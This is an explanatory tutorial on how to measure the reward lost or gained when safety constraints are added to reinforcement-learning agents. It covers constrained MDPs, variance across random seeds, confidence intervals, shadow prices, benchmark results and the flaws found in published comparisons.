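# How to measure what safety constraints cost a reinforcement-learning agent in performance

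## Background on rewards, safety limits and random seeds

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually simulated, and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent has to try actions to learn their effects, and some may be dangerous. Researchers therefore add safety mechanisms: penalties for unsafe behaviour, training algorithms that work under a limit, or filters that replace unsafe actions. A safety mechanism may lower the agent's reward, leave it unchanged or raise it. Telling these outcomes apart takes a careful experiment, because training the same program twice can produce agents with quite different rewards.

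### How an agent learns from reward

At each time step t, the agent observes the state of the environment, chooses an action and receives a reward r_t, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent chooses actions according to its policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network typically computes these probabilities, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights as the agent gains experience.

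An episode is one attempt at the task, from a start state until the task ends or a step limit cuts it off. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode. A robot that earns one point per goal and reaches 18 goals has a return of 18. Its next episode may start somewhere less convenient and bring only 15, so researchers judge a policy by its expected return, the average over all the episodes it could produce:

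$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

Here T is the length of the episode. "Reward" in a table of results usually means an estimate of this average.

Many algorithms train on a slightly different quantity, the discounted return, in which later rewards count for less. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) treat this discount as a setting of the agent. When the task itself has no discount, they recommend measuring performance by the undiscounted total reward.

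### The safety limit and the reward gap

The standard way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the mathematical description of a task: its states, actions and rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and the distribution of start states. The constrained version adds a second signal, the safety cost c_t, and a cost limit d. The agent's problem becomes

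$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where J_c(π) is the expected total of c_t over an episode, just as J_r(π) is the expected total of r_t.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei set c_t to 1 on every step with an unsafe interaction and to 0 otherwise. Their episodes last 1,000 steps and their limit on the average total per episode is 25, so an agent may behave unsafely on an average of 2.5% of its steps. A policy with a safety cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half meets this limit exactly. Some stricter constraints cap the probability that an episode's total passes a threshold.

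In this literature, "cost" means the safety signal c_t, not the reward an agent gives up to be safe. An agent with "low cost" causes few unsafe events, whatever its return.

The loss or gain in return has its own name, the reward gap Δ. It is the return with the safety mechanism minus the return without it:

$$\Delta = J_r(\text{with mechanism}) - J_r(\text{without mechanism})$$

The agent "without" is the unconstrained baseline, the same agent trained without the mechanism. If the baseline averages 20 and the constrained agent averages 17, Δ = −3, a loss in performance. If the constrained agent averages 22, Δ = +2, a gain. Both averages count only the task reward. Some mechanisms subtract a penalty from the reward during training, and if the reported return included that penalty, both unsafe behaviour and poor performance would lower Δ.

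### Four kinds of safety mechanism

The simplest mechanism is a fixed penalty. The agent trains on r_t − λc_t, where the designer picks the weight λ in advance. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can compute the right λ from the desired safety level before training. A weight that is too small leaves the agent unsafe, but raising it too far may stop the agent from learning anything.

A Lagrangian method keeps the penalty but adjusts its weight during training. While the average safety cost is above d the weight rises, and while it is below d the weight falls, though never below zero:

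$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

With a step size η of 0.01, a limit of 25 and a current average of 60, λ grows by 0.35. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains that λ responds late under this rule because it accumulates past violations, so the safety cost can swing above and below the limit throughout training. The paper's method makes λ also respond to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing.

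Trust-region methods restrict how far each update can move the policy. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) chooses, at every update, the policy with the highest estimated return among those that stay close to the current policy and keep the estimated safety cost within d. The new policy must stay close because the estimates come from data collected by the current policy and become unreliable further away from it. Even so, the limit holds only approximately, and the theory allows a single update to exceed it by a bounded amount.

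An action filter, also called a shield, restricts an agent's actions without changing its training objective. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put the shield. It can come before the agent and offer it only safe actions, or come after the agent and replace an action only if it is unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the first arrangement, and at every training step it masks actions whose computed risk is too high.

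Researchers compare such mechanisms on shared sets of simulated tasks. Safety Gym (Ray and colleagues, 2019) has 18 constrained environments in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box among hazards. The layout changes every episode. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds Safety Gym on maintained simulation software and adds more robots, camera-based tasks and tasks for several agents. The newest set, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), runs both simulation and training on a graphics processor and offers eight tasks at three levels of difficulty.

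### Where the randomness comes from

A training run is one agent trained from scratch with one random seed. The seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that turns it into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Chance enters a run in several places:

- the initial weights of the neural network
- the start state of each episode, including any random layout
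- noise in the environment, where the same action can have different results
- exploration, the random choices by which the agent tries out actions
- the sampling of past experience for each update, in algorithms that store it
- the hardware, since many operations on graphics processors do not give exactly the same result every time

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, isolated several of these sources. They wrote a version of deep Q-learning, an algorithm that learns to predict the return of each possible action, in which they could fix every source of chance. They trained agents on the Atari game Breakout and let one source vary at a time, with five runs for each. When everything was fixed, all five runs were identical. When only the initial weights varied, the final scores averaged 108.6 with a standard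 deviation (a measure of spread, defined below) of 47.4. When only the processor arithmetic varied, the standard deviation was 12% of the average.

Rounding errors can matter that much because an agent generates its own training data. A tiny difference in the weights eventually changes one action, which leads to a different state. The agent then learns from different experience, and the two runs drift further apart. With only five runs per source, Nagarajan and colleagues could not rank the sources with confidence or establish that initial weights matter more than exploration. Their fully deterministic program did produce different learning curves on two machines, so a seed alone is not enough to reproduce a run.

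### Training runs and test episodes

After training, researchers usually freeze the policy and run it on test episodes. Returns vary across these episodes, and this variation is distinct from the variation in results across training runs. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measure the two separately in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to a single rat and a training algorithm to a subspecies of rat. Sending the same rat through a maze a thousand times gives an excellent estimate of that rat's ability but very little information about the subspecies.

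A small model puts numbers on this. Let the return of run i in test episode j be

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + b_i + e_{ij}$$

where μ is the algorithm's true average return, b_i is how far the agent from run i lies above or below it, and e_ij is the luck of the episode. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of b_i and σ_e that of e_ij. With n runs and m test episodes per run, the variance of the overall average is

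$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n\,m}$$

More test episodes shrink only the second term. Suppose σ_b = 4 and σ_e = 10, so that luck within an episode is much the larger of the two. The square root of the variance gives the typical error of the average:

| Training runs | Test episodes per run | Typical error of the average return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.12 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.01 |
| 2 | 500 | 2.85 |
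| 10 | 100 | 1.30 |

Testing one agent for 1,000 episodes instead of 100 barely reduces the error, which cannot fall below 4 however many episodes are run. Spreading the same 1,000 episodes over ten agents cuts the error to about a third. An experimenter with a single run also cannot detect the problem, because σ_b cannot be estimated from one agent. The 1,000 returns give a very precise average for that agent, which is easily mistaken for a precise result about the algorithm.

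*Why2Speak* (2026) trained three runs under each of two reward objectives and tested every trained policy for an effect it calls the dependence gap. The effect was statistically significant within each run, but under one of the objectives the three estimates were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Anyone who had trained only the second run would have confidently reported the wrong sign, and further tests of that run would only have made them more confident.

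Researchers therefore usually average each run's test episodes into one score and treat each run as one observation. Tomilin and colleagues train ten agents per method and test each for 128 episodes, so they have ten observations of each method, not 1,280. Someone about to deploy a particular agent needs to know how that agent performs, and many test episodes of it are the right data for that.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

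Suppose five training runs of one agent score 12, 16, 18, 20 and 24, with each score averaged over test episodes. The mean is 18.

The standard deviation describes how far single runs typically lie from the mean. The five squared differences from the mean of 18 are 36, 4, 0, 4 and 36, which add up to 80. Dividing 80 by the number of runs minus one gives 20, and the square root of 20 gives a standard deviation of 4.47.

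The standard error describes how far the mean of the runs is likely to be from the algorithm's true mean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so 4.47/√5 = 2.00. The typical errors in the table above are standard errors.

A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual formula, which Patterson and colleagues give, is

$$\bar{M} \pm t_{n}\,\frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

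with M̄ for the mean, σ̂ for the standard deviation and a multiplier t_n that comes from Student's t-distribution. The multiplier allows for the fact that a few runs give only a rough idea of the standard deviation. It is 4.303 for three runs, 2.776 for five, 2.262 for ten, and it approaches 1.96 as runs accumulate. For the five runs above the interval is 18 ± 5.55, or 12.4 to 23.6.

The 95% means that if many experimenters each trained five agents and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true mean. It does not mean that 95% of runs fall inside the interval. In this example, two of the five runs (12 and 24) lie outside it.

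With 50 runs and the same standard deviation of 4.47, the standard error would drop to 0.63 and the interval would narrow to 18 ± 1.27, but the agents would vary just as much. Papers often confuse the uncertainty in the mean with the variation between agents. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) warn that a narrow band of standard error around a learning curve can hide large differences between runs.

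The t-formula also assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, which matters most when runs are few. Tanaka and Mahmood trained two common algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, and a standard test rejected the bell curve in about two thirds of the cases. Some distributions were lopsided and others had two peaks. On a task where the agent must swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of one algorithm's runs failed and scored near zero, outside the range of one standard deviation either side of the mean.

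## Choosing which difference to estimate

"The cost of safety" can mean several things, including the reward gap Δ between two trained agents and the drop in the best return attainable by any algorithm when the constraint is imposed. This drop depends only on the task and the limit, while Δ also depends on how well each agent happened to learn. The two numbers can therefore differ widely, even in sign, and extra training runs do not bring them together. An experimenter should choose the quantity to estimate, called the estimand, before training anything.

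### The price of the constraint and the two shortfalls

Consider an invented task that lasts 100 steps. At each step the agent picks a fast action, with reward 1 and safety cost 1, or a slow action, with reward 0.4 and safety cost 0. An agent that acts fast on k steps has a safety cost of k and a return of k + 0.4(100 − k), or 40 + 0.6k. Under a cost limit d of at most 100, the best policy acts fast on d steps, so the best attainable return is

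$$J^*(d) = 40 + 0.6\,d$$

Without a limit, the best policy always acts fast and has a return of 100. With d = 25, the best return is 55, so the constraint lowers the best return by 45.

Trained agents usually end up somewhat below the best return. Suppose the unconstrained baseline reaches 92 and the constrained agent reaches 48 while keeping to its limit. The measured gap is −44, which looks like an excellent estimate of a price of 45. It is a coincidence. The baseline fell 8 short of its optimum, the constrained agent fell 7 short of its own, and the two training failures nearly cancelled:

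$$-44 = -45 + 8 - 7$$

The same split holds for any task. Writing J* for the best return without a limit,

$$\Delta = -\underbrace{[J^* - J^*(d)]}_{\text{price}} + \underbrace{[J^* - J_r(\text{without})]}_{\text{baseline's shortfall}} - \underbrace{[J^*(d) - J_r(\text{with})]}_{\text{constrained agent's shortfall}}$$

The price is 45 in every row of this table, and only the quality of training changes:

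| Baseline's return | Constrained agent's return | Baseline's shortfall | Constrained agent's shortfall | Gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 48 | 8 | 7 | −44 |
| 99 | 30 | 1 | 25 | −69 |
| 60 | 54 | 40 | 1 | −6 |
| 50 | 54 | 50 | 1 | +4 |

A safety constraint can never raise the best achievable performance, because every policy that satisfies the constraint is also available to an unconstrained agent. If a constrained agent outperforms an unconstrained baseline and both keep to the rules, the baseline trained badly. Anyone who would otherwise have deployed that baseline still benefits, but the gain is not evidence that the task rewards caution.

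The split needs care when the constrained agent breaks its limit. In the invented task, an agent with an average safety cost of 40 can have a return of up to 64, 9 more than the best return under a limit of 25. At that return, its "shortfall" is negative, and the measured gap understates how much return the constraint takes away. With few runs, it is also uncertain whether an agent meets its limit.

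Which quantity to estimate depends on the decision. An engineer who wants to add a particular mechanism to a working agent needs the gap, including training failures, because those failures will be in the product. Someone deciding how strict a limit should be needs the price, because better algorithms may later remove the rest of the loss. A developer of constrained algorithms needs the constrained agent's shortfall, which is the only part of the gap that a better constrained algorithm can reduce.

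### How the price changes with the limit

In the invented task, every extra unit of permitted safety cost adds the same 0.6 to the best return. In most tasks, the first units add more than later ones. Suppose the slow action earns 0.8 instead of 0.4 on half of the 100 steps. Acting fast then adds only 0.2 on those steps and still adds 0.6 on the others, so the best policy uses its allowance on the others first. The best return rises from 60 at d = 0 to 90 at d = 50, and then only to 100 at d = 100.

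A curve that rises more and more slowly like this is concave, and the best return is concave in d for every constrained Markov decision process with bounded rewards. We can see why by tossing a fair coin before each episode to choose between the best policy for a limit of 10 and the best policy for a limit of 30. The average safety cost is then at most 20, and the average return is halfway between the two policies' returns. The best return at a limit of 20 is at least that high, so the curve never falls below a straight line between any two of its points.

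Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved this without the coin toss in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019). They describe each policy by its occupation measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. Return and safety cost are both weighted sums over this measure. Any mixture of two occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some policy, so one ordinary policy can match the return and safety cost of the coin toss.

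Their main theorem also explains the slope of the curve. It adds the condition that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. There is then a penalty weight λ*, the optimal Lagrange multiplier, for which the highest value of

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda^*\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

over all policies is exactly J*(d). Now take the best policy for some other limit d′. Its return is J*(d′) and its safety cost is at most d′, so its penalised return is at least J*(d′) − λ*(d′ − d). No policy's penalised return exceeds J*(d), and therefore

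$$J^*(d') \le J^*(d) + \lambda^*\,(d' - d)$$

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ*. It touches the curve at d and never falls below it, so λ* is the slope of the curve at d, unless the curve has a corner there. In the original invented task, λ* is 0.6, so the fast action is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 after the penalty, the same as the slow one.

Economists call such a multiplier a shadow price, which is the return gained by relaxing the limit by one unit. *CLAUSE* (2025) applies the same result to a system that searches a knowledge graph under budgets for graph edges, latency and tokens. The multiplier on its token budget is the accuracy gained per additional token.

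The slope at one limit, λ*, also gives an upper bound on the total performance loss. If the unconstrained optimum has a safety cost of c₀, setting d′ = c₀ in the inequality shows that the loss is at most λ*(c₀ − d). In the original task this bound is 0.6 × 75 = 45, which equals the true loss because the curve is straight. In the version with two kinds of step, the bound is still 45, but the true loss at d = 25 is only 25. A single multiplier can therefore be a poor estimate of the loss when the limit is far below the unconstrained agent's safety cost.

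The shadow price can be large when a limit is barely attainable. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the fact that if some policy can stay under the limit by a margin, that margin bounds the multiplier. In the invented task with d = 25, always acting slowly leaves a margin of 25 and gives up 15 points of return, so λ* is at most 15/25 = 0.6. As the margin shrinks towards zero, the bound goes to infinity, and even a slight tightening of the limit may greatly reduce return.

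The multiplier that a Lagrangian algorithm logs during training is at best a rough estimate of the shadow price. The policy may be far from optimal, the multiplier may still be oscillating, and rescaling the reward changes its value. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, scale rewards by 0.1 during training.

### One limit or several

The performance gap varies with the safety limit, so measuring it at a single limit gives only one point on a curve. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents under limits of 15, 25 and 35 using PPO-Lagrangian, the Lagrangian version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm with no safety constraint. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the return by substantially more than loosening it from 25 to 35 raised it.

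Concavity predicts this pattern for the best attainable return, but the experiment measured only PPO-Lagrangian's return, and that algorithm may also learn less well under a strict limit. The extra loss at 15 could come from a lower best attainable return, a larger gap between that return and what PPO-Lagrangian achieved, or both.

Using several limits also gives an easy check on training. Suppose agents trained at limits of 15 and 35 have returns of 40 and 60. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an average return of 50 with an average safety cost of at most 25. If the agent trained at a limit of 25 only reaches 45, it falls at least 5 short of the optimum, even if the optimum is unknown. The returns are estimates, so a small shortfall may be due to chance.

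Measuring the performance difference at several constraint limits takes more computing time because each limit needs its own training runs. With ten runs each, a baseline and three limits take 40 runs, while a baseline and one limit take 20. The resulting curve is far more informative than a single estimate if the limit is still undecided or was chosen for convenience. If a regulation or other outside requirement fixes the limit, the extra runs are better used at that limit.

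### Finding the best attainable return

Separating the performance lost to the safety constraint from the amount by which trained agents fall short of the optimum requires knowing the true optimum. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that linear programming can find it for a small task with a known model. The unknowns of the linear program are the entries of the occupation measure. Solving it once with the constraint and once without gives two optimal returns, and the difference between them is the performance lost to the constraint.

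Some larger tasks can also be solved exactly. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine environments based on industrial planning problems, such as running power stations and managing stock. Most are deterministic, so the exact solver Gurobi can find the best plan that satisfies every constraint. The researchers then trained eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms on the same problems.

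In the inventory task, the optimum is 11,266. The best learned agent reached 7,599 with no safety cost, about a third below the optimum. A classical rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a threshold reached 10,949, within 3% of the optimum. Most of the learned agent's shortfall therefore comes from failing to learn a good policy, which could easily have gone unnoticed in a comparison with another learned agent.

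In the power-station scheduling task, returns are negative because they are operating costs. The optimum is −197,258. FOCOPS, a constrained trust-region method, reached −220,312 with no safety cost, a shortfall of 23,054, or about 12%.

Three details limit what these optima can be used for:

- The solver allowed no violations at all, whereas the agents had a cost limit of 25. Only agents with a safety cost of about zero face the same problem as the solver.
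- Ramanujam and colleagues solved the constrained problem only. Their optima give the constrained agent's shortfall but not the price, which would take a second solution without the safety constraints.
- In the one task with random machine failures, the solver knew every failure in advance. No agent can know that, so the solver's result is an upper bound and the shortfall computed from it is too large.

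Ramanujam and colleagues count a task as solved to "reasonable optimality" if an agent comes within 35% of the optimal reward and keeps its safety cost below 25. This standard is sensible for checking whether an algorithm works at all, but it is much too loose for measuring how much safety constraints reduce performance, because a 35% shortfall can easily be larger than the reduction being measured.

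### What the gap reveals when the optimum is unknown

No solver can compute the best possible return for simulated robots, but two simple bounds still help. Both follow from one fact, that the best possible return is at least as high as any return an agent has reached.

If a constrained agent stays within its safety limit and still earns a higher return than the unconstrained baseline, the baseline falls short of the best possible return by at least the difference. On the second level of Point Goal, where a simple robot must reach goals among hazards, Tomilin and colleagues report an average return of 73.3 for FOCOPS, which was constrained, and 30.0 for PPO, which was free to ignore the hazards. FOCOPS had a safety cost of 24.6, just within the limit of 25, while PPO's was 97.3. PPO therefore fell at least about 43 short of the return the task allows. Treating PPO's return as the best possible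 would imply that a safety constraint can raise the maximum return, which is impossible.

If the baseline already meets the limit, any loss in the constrained agent is entirely the constrained agent's own shortfall. The baseline's policy was open to it, and it failed to find anything as good. This happened on the first level of two of the benchmark's tasks:

| Task | Agent | Return | Safety cost (limit 25) |
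|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Height | PPO | 5,230 | 20.2 |
| Humanoid Height | PPO-Lagrangian | 2,793 | 6.4 |
| Walker Pathway | PPO | 8,262 | 15.0 |
| Walker Pathway | PPO-Lagrangian | 8,974 | 16.6 |
| Walker Pathway | FOCOPS | 877 | 6.2 |

In Humanoid Height, a human-shaped robot must move forward under a low ceiling. PPO stayed under the ceiling well enough with no constraint, so it would be a mistake to report PPO-Lagrangian's gap of −2,437 as the performance lost by staying under it.

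The size of this loss is odd, because a Lagrangian penalty that starts at zero should stay there while the agent is within its limit, and PPO-Lagrangian would then train on the same objective as PPO. One possible explanation is that the implementation adjusts the penalty by comparing the safety cost per step with the limit divided by the full episode length. If the robot falls over early, the short episode can exceed this per-step limit and raise the penalty even though its total cost stays below 25. Variation between training runs may also contribute, but in either case the loss comes from training.

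*Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which even the highest-cost policy stays within the budget, so the constraint has no effect and the optimal multiplier is zero. A baseline that meets the limit is weaker evidence that the constraint has no effect, because a better unconstrained agent might exceed it. In Humanoid Height, Tomilin and colleagues also trained SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), an unconstrained algorithm that reuses stored experience, and it exceeded the limit. The limit may therefore lower the best achievable reward on this task, which the comparison with PPO cannot reveal.

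An experimenter should check the baseline's safety cost before training any constrained agents. If that cost is below the limit, a stricter limit or a harder level will usually make the experiment more useful. For example, PPO's safety cost rises to 36.7 on the third level of Walker Pathway.

### Final policy or reward over training

The gap so far compares finished agents. That is the right comparison when training happens in a simulator and only the final policy goes to work. An agent that learns on the job, such as a robot training in a real warehouse, also earns or loses while it learns. The natural estimand is then the average gap over the whole of training,

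$$\Delta_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{N}\int_0^N \big[R_{\text{with}}(t) - R_{\text{without}}(t)\big]\,dt$$

where R(t) is the average return after t training steps and N is the total number of steps.

The final gap and the average gap over training can differ considerably. Suppose the baseline's score climbs steadily from 0 to 92 over the first half of training and stays there, for an average of 69. The constrained agent's score climbs steadily from 0 to 48 over the first quarter and stays there, for an average of 42. The final gap is −44, but the average gap is −27 because the constrained agent has less to learn and reaches its final score sooner.

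Tomilin and colleagues measure learning speed with reward efficiency, the average return over training divided by the best final return among the constrained methods on that task. P3O, which raises its penalty whenever the agent breaks the limit, had the highest average efficiency on the easiest level, at 0.59, against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian. It also exceeded the limit most during training on every task but one. A table of final results would show neither the faster learning nor the extra unsafe behaviour that came with it. Because the score isn't scaled to the unconstrained baseline, it ranks constrained methods against each other but doesn't measure their gap to the baseline.

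A comparison of final policies also needs a definition of "final". The experimenter has to choose a training budget, since an agent that is behind after 10 million steps may have caught up after 500 million. They also have to choose how much of the end of training to average. Ray and colleagues average their reference returns over the last five rounds of training to reduce noise. If the mechanism is an action filter, the experimenter must also decide whether to test the agent with the filter on or off.

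### Absolute or normalised return

The gap on a single task is best reported in the task's own units, because readers can easily understand a loss of three goals per episode. Averaging over several tasks requires a common scale, since otherwise Walker Pathway, with returns in the thousands, would outweigh Point Goal, with returns in the tens.

Ray and colleagues put the 18 constrained tasks of Safety Gym on one scale by dividing each result by that of unconstrained PPO on the same task. They use three measures:

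$$\bar J_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}} \qquad \bar M_c = \frac{\max(0,\ J_c - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\ J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d)} \qquad \bar\rho_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}}$$

The normalised return J̄_r is the agent's return divided by PPO's. The normalised violation M̄_c is the amount by which the agent exceeds the limit, divided by PPO's excess, and it is 0 for an agent within the limit. The constant ε (one millionth) prevents division by zero. The cost rate ρ_c is the total safety cost over all of training divided by the number of steps, so it includes unsafe events while the agent was still learning.

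Their 2019 scores, with a limit of 25 and three seeds per task, are mainly of historical interest, but they illustrate well which questions we can and cannot answer with such a number. TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) is a second unconstrained algorithm, and CPO stands for Constrained Policy Optimization.

| Algorithm | Safety constraint | Normalised return | Normalised cost rate | Normalised violation |
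|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | no | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | no | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |
| CPO | yes | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | yes | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | yes | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |

The 0.24 for PPO-Lagrangian is the share of PPO's final return that this implementation kept, on average over these 18 tasks, at a limit of 25. It does not show that safety reduces the attainable return by 76%, because Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warn that the results do not show the best each algorithm can do. PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.0 with the four-legged robot, and they describe the constrained algorithms as struggling to learn safe walking at all. Those tasks lower the average because training failed, and nobody knows how much the constraint itself reduces the attainable return on them.

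CPO's violation of 0.593 means that on average it removed only about 40% of PPO's excess over the limit. The much smaller loss suggested by its return of 0.784 therefore corresponds to a looser limit than 25 and doesn't estimate the gap at 25.

The choice of baseline also matters. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO both build on TRPO, so the reward gap as defined here compares them with TRPO, not PPO. On the six tasks with the simplest robot, CPO scored 1.005 and TRPO scored 1.436, with PPO's score set to 1. CPO therefore lost about 30% relative to TRPO, though it showed no loss relative to PPO.

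The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. For researchers with little computing power, Ray and colleagues recommend a smaller set of six varied tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.565 on that set and 0.331 on the larger one, while CPO scored 1.021 and 0.784. Either set is a valid choice, so an average loss from safety is meaningful only for a specified set of tasks.

Dividing by the baseline's return also causes problems, because that return is itself an estimate. If PPO's true average on a task is 20 but three runs happen to average 16, a constrained agent with a return of 10 scores 0.63 instead of 0.50, and every other algorithm's score on that task rises too. When the baseline's return is close to zero, small errors produce enormous ratios. When returns are negative, a worse return gives a higher ratio. In the power-station task, dividing FOCOPS's −220,312 by the optimum of −197,258 gives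 1.12, which looks like a 12% gain although it is a 12% loss. Experimenters can avoid these problems by fixing a low and a high reference return before seeing the results, then subtracting the low reference from every return and dividing by the difference between the two references.

### Writing the estimand down

The experimenter can state all of these choices in one sentence before the first training run. For the first level of Point Goal, it might read: "the mean difference in final undiscounted return per episode, after 500 million training steps, between PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 25 and PPO with the same shared settings." Tomilin and colleagues report average returns of 34.3 for PPO-Lagrangian and 36.6 for PPO, so the estimate is −2.3, while the safety cost is 24.9 with PPO-Lagrangian and 100.4 with PPO. For the second level, the estimate is −13.3.

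## How published comparisons have failed and how to set up a fair one

A measured reward gap between agents with and without a safety mechanism should reflect only that mechanism. In published comparisons, the two agents have also differed in their random seeds, code, start states and tuning effort. Any of these differences can produce a gap as large as the one the experimenter wants to measure. Extra training runs make the estimate more precise by averaging out variation between seeds, but they don't remove the bias from the other differences.

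### Ten runs of one program

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two average curves look as if they came from different algorithms, and a two-sample t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

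The t-value is the difference between the group means divided by its standard error. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups come from the same distribution. In this experiment they do, because the same program produced all ten runs, so any significant result is a false positive. Henderson and colleagues instead write that changing the seeds was enough to create statistically different distributions.

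It is also unclear what the two numbers measure. Henderson and colleagues describe an average t-test across the whole of training. With t at −9.09, a single test of five scores against five would give a p-value of at most 0.0008, and a test that pooled hundreds of points from each group would give a far smaller one. They probably ran a test at each point on the curves and averaged the results. That average describes a typical point in training. Including many points does not make it stronger evidence, because an agent that is ahead after 1 million steps is usually still ahead after 1.1 million.

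If every pair of points on a run's curve has correlation ρ, then m points are worth only

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 points and a correlation of 0.9, this comes to 1.1. Suppose two groups of five runs differ by 3 points of return, and the standard deviation within each group is 4. With one score per run, t is 1.19 and p is 0.27, which is no evidence of a difference. Someone who treats 100 points from each run as separate observations gets a t of 11.9 from the same ten agents.

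The choice of split also matters, because an experimenter who looks through all the splits will always find a significant difference. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. A permutation test's p-value is the share of these splits that give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so it can never fall below 1/126, or about 0.008. Six of the 126 splits are therefore significant at the 5% level, whatever the ten scores are.

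The experiment still shows that two averages of five runs can lie far apart when the runs differ only in their random seeds. It can't show how often this happens, because it is one split of one set of runs. Experimenters can measure that by training the baseline on two sets of seeds, labeling one set "safe", and running the full analysis on both. If repeated comparisons of this kind often produce gaps as large as the one between the real safe agent and the baseline, their own experiment has too few runs.

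Henderson and colleagues also criticise papers that train several agents and report only the best few. If scores follow a bell curve, the best five of ten runs average 0.74 standard deviations above the true mean. With a standard deviation of 4, doing this for the safe agent alone would shift the reward gap by about 3 points. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the list of seeds in advance and reporting every run on it, including the ones that failed.

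### Different code under the same name

Researchers often take a baseline from one software library and build their own method on another, assuming that PPO is the same algorithm in every library. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, found 23 papers that rely on this assumption. They tested it by training PPO from five libraries on 56 Atari games with the same settings, running each version five times per game, for a total of 1,400 runs.

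Scores in every game were scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is a professional human tester. Half of the runs with Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines scored above 1, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers later traced their library's poor results to a misleading code example in its repository, which any user might have copied.

Hundal and colleagues estimated how often a run from one library would beat a run from another, averaged over all the games, and the three better libraries tied. When they tested each of the 56 games separately, they found differences at p < 0.05 in nine. About three such results would appear by chance even if the libraries were identical. A strict correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, leaves four: Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull.

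In the game Atlantis, Baselines averaged 2,088,141 points, against 881,192 for Stable Baselines3 and 946,388 for CleanRL, because its default settings let episodes run past 108,000 frames and the other two libraries' did not. When Hundal and colleagues set the same limit in all three libraries, Baselines averaged 848,218. This change removed the significant difference in three of the nine games. Two other differences in the code, in how the libraries clip and average gradients, did not matter, but only testing could establish that.

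Hundal and colleagues also used a different implementation of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, to repeat an earlier study of its best settings. Two of the earlier study's three conclusions changed. A network that had clearly performed best now tied with a smaller one, and leaving rewards unscaled no longer beat scaling them. These results are weaker evidence than the Atari scores because each setting had five runs, which may be too few to show a difference between tied settings.

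Differences between implementations of the same algorithm can easily exceed a plausible performance loss from safety constraints. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same small network and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. If a safe agent used the second implementation and its baseline used the first, the experimenter would report a loss of about 1,100 even if the safety mechanism had no effect.

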